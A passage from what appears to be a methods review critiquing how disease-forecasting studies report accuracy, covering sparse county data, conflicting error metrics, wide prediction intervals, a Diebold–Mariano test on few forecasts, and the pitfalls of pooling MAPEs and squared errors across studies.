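The provincial result doesn't carry over to single counties, where the data are sparse. Shandong's 136 counties and districts averaged 0.6 cases each per month over the 15 years and 0.3 in 2024. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, at least three quarters of the county-months in 2024 would have had no cases. Duan and colleagues recommend Holt–Winters to support prevention in "key areas", but they tested it only on the provincial total.

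The Anhui results show a similar divide between large and small counts. The ensemble's RMSE is 2,042 cases, less than half the 4,285 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The Anhui study states that the ensemble was best on all metrics, but its MAPE is higher than XGBoost's (32.5% against 26.1%). XGBoost was probably better in quiet weeks and worse at the winter peak. Separate errors for those two periods would show which model suits a department that wants to notice the start of a season.

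Prediction intervals can reveal a problem that a single error figure hides. For 2022, the Somali study forecasts 9,018 dengue cases with a 95% interval from −667 to 18,755. For 2023, the interval runs from −9,786 to 28,263. Both intervals include zero, so they don't rule out a year without dengue. The study recommends the model for a national early warning system that would send supplies to high-risk zones months before the peak, but one national figure per year can't show when or where a peak will come. The study acknowledges that yearly data smooth out seasonal changes.

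A ranking can also depend on very few forecasts. For COVID-19 deaths, Mahmud and colleagues report that the hybrid significantly outperformed ARIMA on a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two forecasts' errors differ by more than chance would explain. Over the 39 test days, however, the two models are nearly tied. The hybrid has a slightly lower RMSE (59.4 against 60.1) but a slightly higher MAE (45.1 against 43.6). The test statistic of 3.11 and p-value of 0.021 match a calculation that uses only seven forecasts, presumably those for the final week. In that week ARIMA predicted about 225 deaths every day, while the actual figure ranged from about 290 to 590. The difference is probably real for those seven days, but the test provides little evidence about the other 32.

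The researchers report no significant differences for new cases and recoveries, and they acknowledge that relying on one split may limit how well the results generalize. But their discussion cites MAPEs of 10.58% for cases and 2.626% for deaths, while the test results are 6.43% and 15.28%. A reader should use the figures in the results tables, which at least agree with one another.

### Why percentages from different studies should not be pooled

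Reviewers have to ask the same questions about many papers at once. In *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, Zhang (2026) reviewed 34 studies of disease surveillance systems and planned to pool their MAPEs, but only two MAPEs were available, 2.28% for forecasts one day ahead and 8.56% for six days ahead. Both came from *Forecasting Hospital Visits Due to Influenza Based on Emergency Department Visits*, in which Hong, Son and colleagues (2022) predicted the number of influenza patients in South Korea from a seven-day moving average of emergency visits for fever.

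Zhang judged that pooling the one-day and six-day errors would be inappropriate and listed them separately. Their average, 5.4%, would describe neither horizon. But the separate errors don't show whether the model was less skilful at six days than at one. Its error grew 3.8-fold between the two horizons. The typical error of a persistence forecast would grow about 2.4-fold if daily changes were independent, and sixfold if cases rose in a straight line. The model could therefore have become worse or better relative to persistence, and a reader would need the persistence forecast's error at both horizons to find out which.

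Pooling different diseases and places is even worse. The Malaysian and Shandong MAPEs average about 20%, but one forecast is slightly better than a flat line and the other may be close to the best accuracy that random variation allows.

Squared errors have a similar problem because they depend on the number of cases. Zhang pooled the mean squared errors of measles forecasts for five European countries, which ranged from 11.8 in Italy to 151.6 in Spain. The pooled value was 34.5, but the expected range for another country was 1.7 to 691, and Zhang calls the analysis exploratory. Pooling each model's skill against the same baseline, at the same horizon, would remove the differences in scale, but reviewers can do this only if the original papers report the baseline's error.
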